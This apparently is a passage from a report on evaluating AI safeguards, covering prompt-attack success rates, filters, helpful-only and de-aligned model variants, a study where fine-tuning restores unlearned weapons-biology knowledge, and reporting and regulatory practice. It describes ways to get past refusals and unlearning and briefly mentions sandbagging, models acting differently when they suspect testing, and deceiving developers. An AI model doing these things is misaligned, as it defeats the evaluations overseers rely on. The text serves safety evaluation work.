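Here a variant's success shows that the underlying model has an ability, but not that users can reach it. Suppose that a prompt attack makes the original model answer a harmful request with probability q, and that the filters miss the answer with probability f. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

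P = 1 − (1 − qf)ⁿ

With q at 20% and f at 5%, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time. A hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, but if the provider closes the account after ten, the chance is about 10%. Knowing that a de-aligned variant answers 95% of the same requests helps to estimate how much harm an answer could do if a user obtained one, but it does not help to estimate q, f or n.

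The tester should also measure f on attacks that already work against the model, because a request worded to mislead the model may also mislead the filter. If it does, multiplying separately measured rates could make the service look much safer than it is.

OpenAI estimates something close to q for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI runs these tests without its production classifiers, which it says make harmful help much harder to obtain. Switching off the classifiers leaves the model's safety training in place, whereas de-alignment removes it.

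The measured contribution of each safeguard depends on which one a tester removes first. In the example, prompt attacks succeed 1% of the time against the full service and 20% of the time with the filters off, and the de-aligned variant answers 95% of requests without filters. Safety training seems to prevent far more than the filters do when the filters are removed first. But if the filters missed 5% of the variant's harmful answers, the same share they miss in the prompt attacks, the variant behind filters would give harmful answers only 4.75% of the time. Safety training would then lower the rate by less than four points. A developer that wants to know what each safeguard contributes has to test all four combinations of safety training and filters, with each on or off.

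A report also has to state which safeguards were active for every model it compares. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test, while Astra never did. This is a fair comparison of the two models only if Astra also ran without those safeguards.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different levels of protection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 4.8 answers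 blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. The answer a Fable user gets to a blocked request therefore depends on the older model, however capable a de-aligned Fable might be.

In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. Comparing a matched pair of models cannot test that claim, because neither model includes the filters.

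Filters can also distort measurements of ability. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. If Anthropic had left those safeguards on, some blocked requests might have counted as failures, making Opus 5.5 look less skilled than it is.

A company's official risk rating may likewise describe a model's ability rather than the public's access to it. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the rating does not mean every user can get such an attack by asking for it.

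### Using tampering to predict prompt attacks

A developer can still learn something about prompt attacks by tampering with its own model. The most thorough test of this idea comes from Che and colleagues, who used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of weapons-relevant biology in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then attacked every model in 11 ways. Five were prompt attacks. Of the six tampering attacks, two disturbed the model's internal representations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, including one that used harmless text.

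Each attack had to apply the same change to every question, so it was less likely to succeed by forcing a particular answer instead of recovering knowledge.

To find the best version from each method, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

S = [(W − W′) − (G − G′)] / (W − 0.25)

W is the original model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and W′ is its accuracy after unlearning. G and G′ are its general ability scores before and after unlearning, and 0.25 is the accuracy from guessing. A model that loses all the targeted knowledge and nothing else scores 1, and an unchanged model scores 0. The table gives results for the original model and for the best version from each of five of the eight methods.

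| Unlearning method | Accuracy before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
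| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed almost all of the knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back. Fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy within 16 steps in every model that had kept its general ability. A single step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted all but one of nine fine-tuning attacks, but this resistance was of little value because its models often had trouble writing fluently.

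Che and colleagues then asked whether developers could use tampering to gauge the risk from prompt attacks they had not tried. For each model, they compared the better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied its own prompt attacks, which only the team members linked to the institute could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 models.

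Including tampering attacks also improved predictions of how badly the worst prompt attack would affect each model. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation rose from r = 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks to r = 0.83 when some were tampering attacks. The share of the variation explained (r²) rose from about 59% to 69%, which is a useful improvement but leaves almost a third unexplained.

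The strongest attack predicted the success of prompt attacks less well than a milder one did. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text tracked the success of the ordinary prompt attacks and, less closely, the institute's. A developer that wants to know which of several models is most vulnerable to prompts might therefore learn more from these milder attacks. Harmful fine-tuning is more useful for a cautious estimate of the worst case, because it usually recovers more than prompts do.

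Tampering does not set a guaranteed upper limit on what prompts can achieve. Che and colleagues showed that the score after fine-tuning is usually at least as high as the score after the best prompt attack the testers found. But a stronger prompt attack may exist, and their experiment cannot show that fine-tuning would match it. The number of exceptions rose from one to five when the comparison switched to the institute's attacks. Even the original Llama scored four points higher after the best prompt attack than after the best tampering attack, although a gap that small may be due to chance.

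The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because they all come from the same original model and the eight versions from each unlearning method are snapshots of one training run. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not independent, so they avoid formal significance tests. Another family of models, or a much larger model, might behave differently.

More importantly for de-alignment, the main experiment tested unlearned knowledge, not refusals. The refusal experiment used only nine models, again all versions of the same Llama, with one of them uncensored. Fine-tuning still tended to succeed more often than prompt attacks, but their success rates showed no clear correlation. Tampering did correlate with a separate multi-turn attack from the testing company Haize Labs, but nine models are too few to give that result much weight. A developer can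 reasonably use a fine-tuned variant as a cautious planning estimate for a closed model, but the figure of 64 out of 65 does not measure how reliable that estimate is for refusals.

### How developers use helpful-only models

In early 2025, few developers published results for a model both with and without its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's report on o1 made this comparison in some detail. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models for dangerous capabilities, but it did not say how often those versions refused and gave no matching results for the released models. Google reported dangerous-capability tests only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Meta described some Llama 3.1 tests as running "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of comparable tests.

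Anthropic has since described its use of helpful-only models more fully in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers tests on several helpful-only snapshots, several snapshots with broad safety training and the final release candidate. The company uses snapshots from different points in training to see how capabilities related to catastrophic risks develop, which can give an early warning. This also produces more closely matched pairs than an outsider could make, because both models come from the same developer's training process.

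Anthropic also checked whether the Opus 4.6 models were holding back. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only snapshot, for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low effort. Mowshowitz quotes the report's description of this check in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The check is worthwhile, but it could miss a model that underperforms without showing it in what it writes.

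Anthropic reports results for two versions of Claude Opus 5 on a test of running covert influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign on its own, and the fully trained version refused. These results suggest that, at the time of the test, a user who got past the refusals would have gained little.

That kind of reassurance has to be checked again for each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that its helpful-only variant was more capable on the influence test than Opus 5, though slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. In separate agentic tests, run without the additional safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 itself refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. If the production safeguards work, users of the full service would get harmful help less often than these tests suggest.

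Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being in a test appeared more often in the outputs of the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A helpful-only version could have the same problem, so removing refusals does not by itself make a test realistic.

### The case for reporting both results

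Bowen and colleagues argue that every developer of advanced models should report results with and without safeguards, because a model that lacks dangerous abilities calls for different precautions from one that only refuses to use them. If a model lacks the abilities, weak refusals are mainly a concern for later models. If it has them and reliably refuses, offering it as a service with safeguards may be acceptable, but publishing its weights would not be, and the developer should invest heavily in preventing their theft. If it has them and often complies, the developer needs better safeguards before releasing it in any form.

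They illustrate this with four models that were current in early 2025. They estimated the models' ability from multiple-choice chemistry questions, and their willingness from 39 open-ended questions that a classifier had labelled unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
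| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If an accuracy above 60% is unacceptably dangerous, o1 might be suitable for a guarded service, but GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release. The other two models might be safe even if their weights were released. If the limit is 80%, all four are acceptable, and GPT-4o's high compliance matters mostly for future models. A developer who tested only the models' ability would have had no reason to treat o1 and GPT-4o differently.

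Bowen and colleagues do not present these figures as definitive safety assessments. With 39 questions, a compliance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. They also had no helpful-only versions of these models, so they measured ability on the released ones. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but it would not work for tasks the released models refuse to attempt.

One objection is that a developer needs only one convincing argument that its model is safe. It could show that a helpful-only version cannot do serious harm, in which case the released version's refusal rate hardly matters, or that the released version reliably refuses, in which case the hidden ability may not matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help developers and governments prepare for later models and for the failure of safeguards. The objection has some force for a clearly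 harmless model, since testing its refusals would not change the decision to release it. It is much weaker for a dangerous model, because testers cannot try every prompt attack and so cannot be sure that the refusals are reliable.

Critics also object that capability tests can miss abilities that a better method would reveal. Bowen and colleagues agree, and recommend treating the results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. The advice is sound, but they do not say how large the margin should be. Testers can make the lower bound more informative by putting as much effort into the altered model as a serious attacker might, as the gpt-oss study shows.

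Making a helpful-only model also creates a security risk, because a thief who stole it would not need to remove any refusals. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this. The risk is a poor reason to exempt companies that already make such models for their own tests. A developer that would have to create one only for a report would be taking on a real additional risk, and might do better to delete the model after testing.

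They concede that their proposal mainly addresses misuse. A model that deceives its developers could behave well in both sets of tests, and measuring its capabilities would reveal little about its intentions.

Publishing detailed results could help attackers choose which model to de-align. Bowen and colleagues therefore suggest that developers state publicly whether a model crosses set thresholds and confidentially give the full methods and results to a government institute. They also want common definitions, so that a model is described as having no safeguards only if it complies with every request it can fulfil.

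### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act leaves many details to a Code of Practice and does not itself require tests with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues quote the second draft of that code, in which the drafters asked developers to compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". The drafters also called for separate tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop these provisions. The second draft is evidence of what the drafters wanted at that stage, but it doesn't establish what developers have to do now, because the final Code followed in July 2025.

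Article 92 of the Act gives the authorities power to evaluate general-purpose models themselves, through a developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. If the interface gave access only to the guarded model, officials could test how well the safeguards work, but when the model refused a task, they would not learn whether it could do it. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend that governments have access to helpful-only versions under strict security.

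Bowen and colleagues examined SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but it did not explicitly require them to report both sets of results. A developer might have shown reasonable care with evidence about only one version of its model.

Outside testers have often had to work with the released version. Bowen and colleagues found that in early 2025 independent evaluators, including the UK institute, mainly tested models with their safeguards in place, possibly because they could not get other versions. Access has improved in at least one case. According to Help Net Security, the UK institute, the evaluation organisation METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. They would still have needed a helpful-only version to get past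 its trained refusals.
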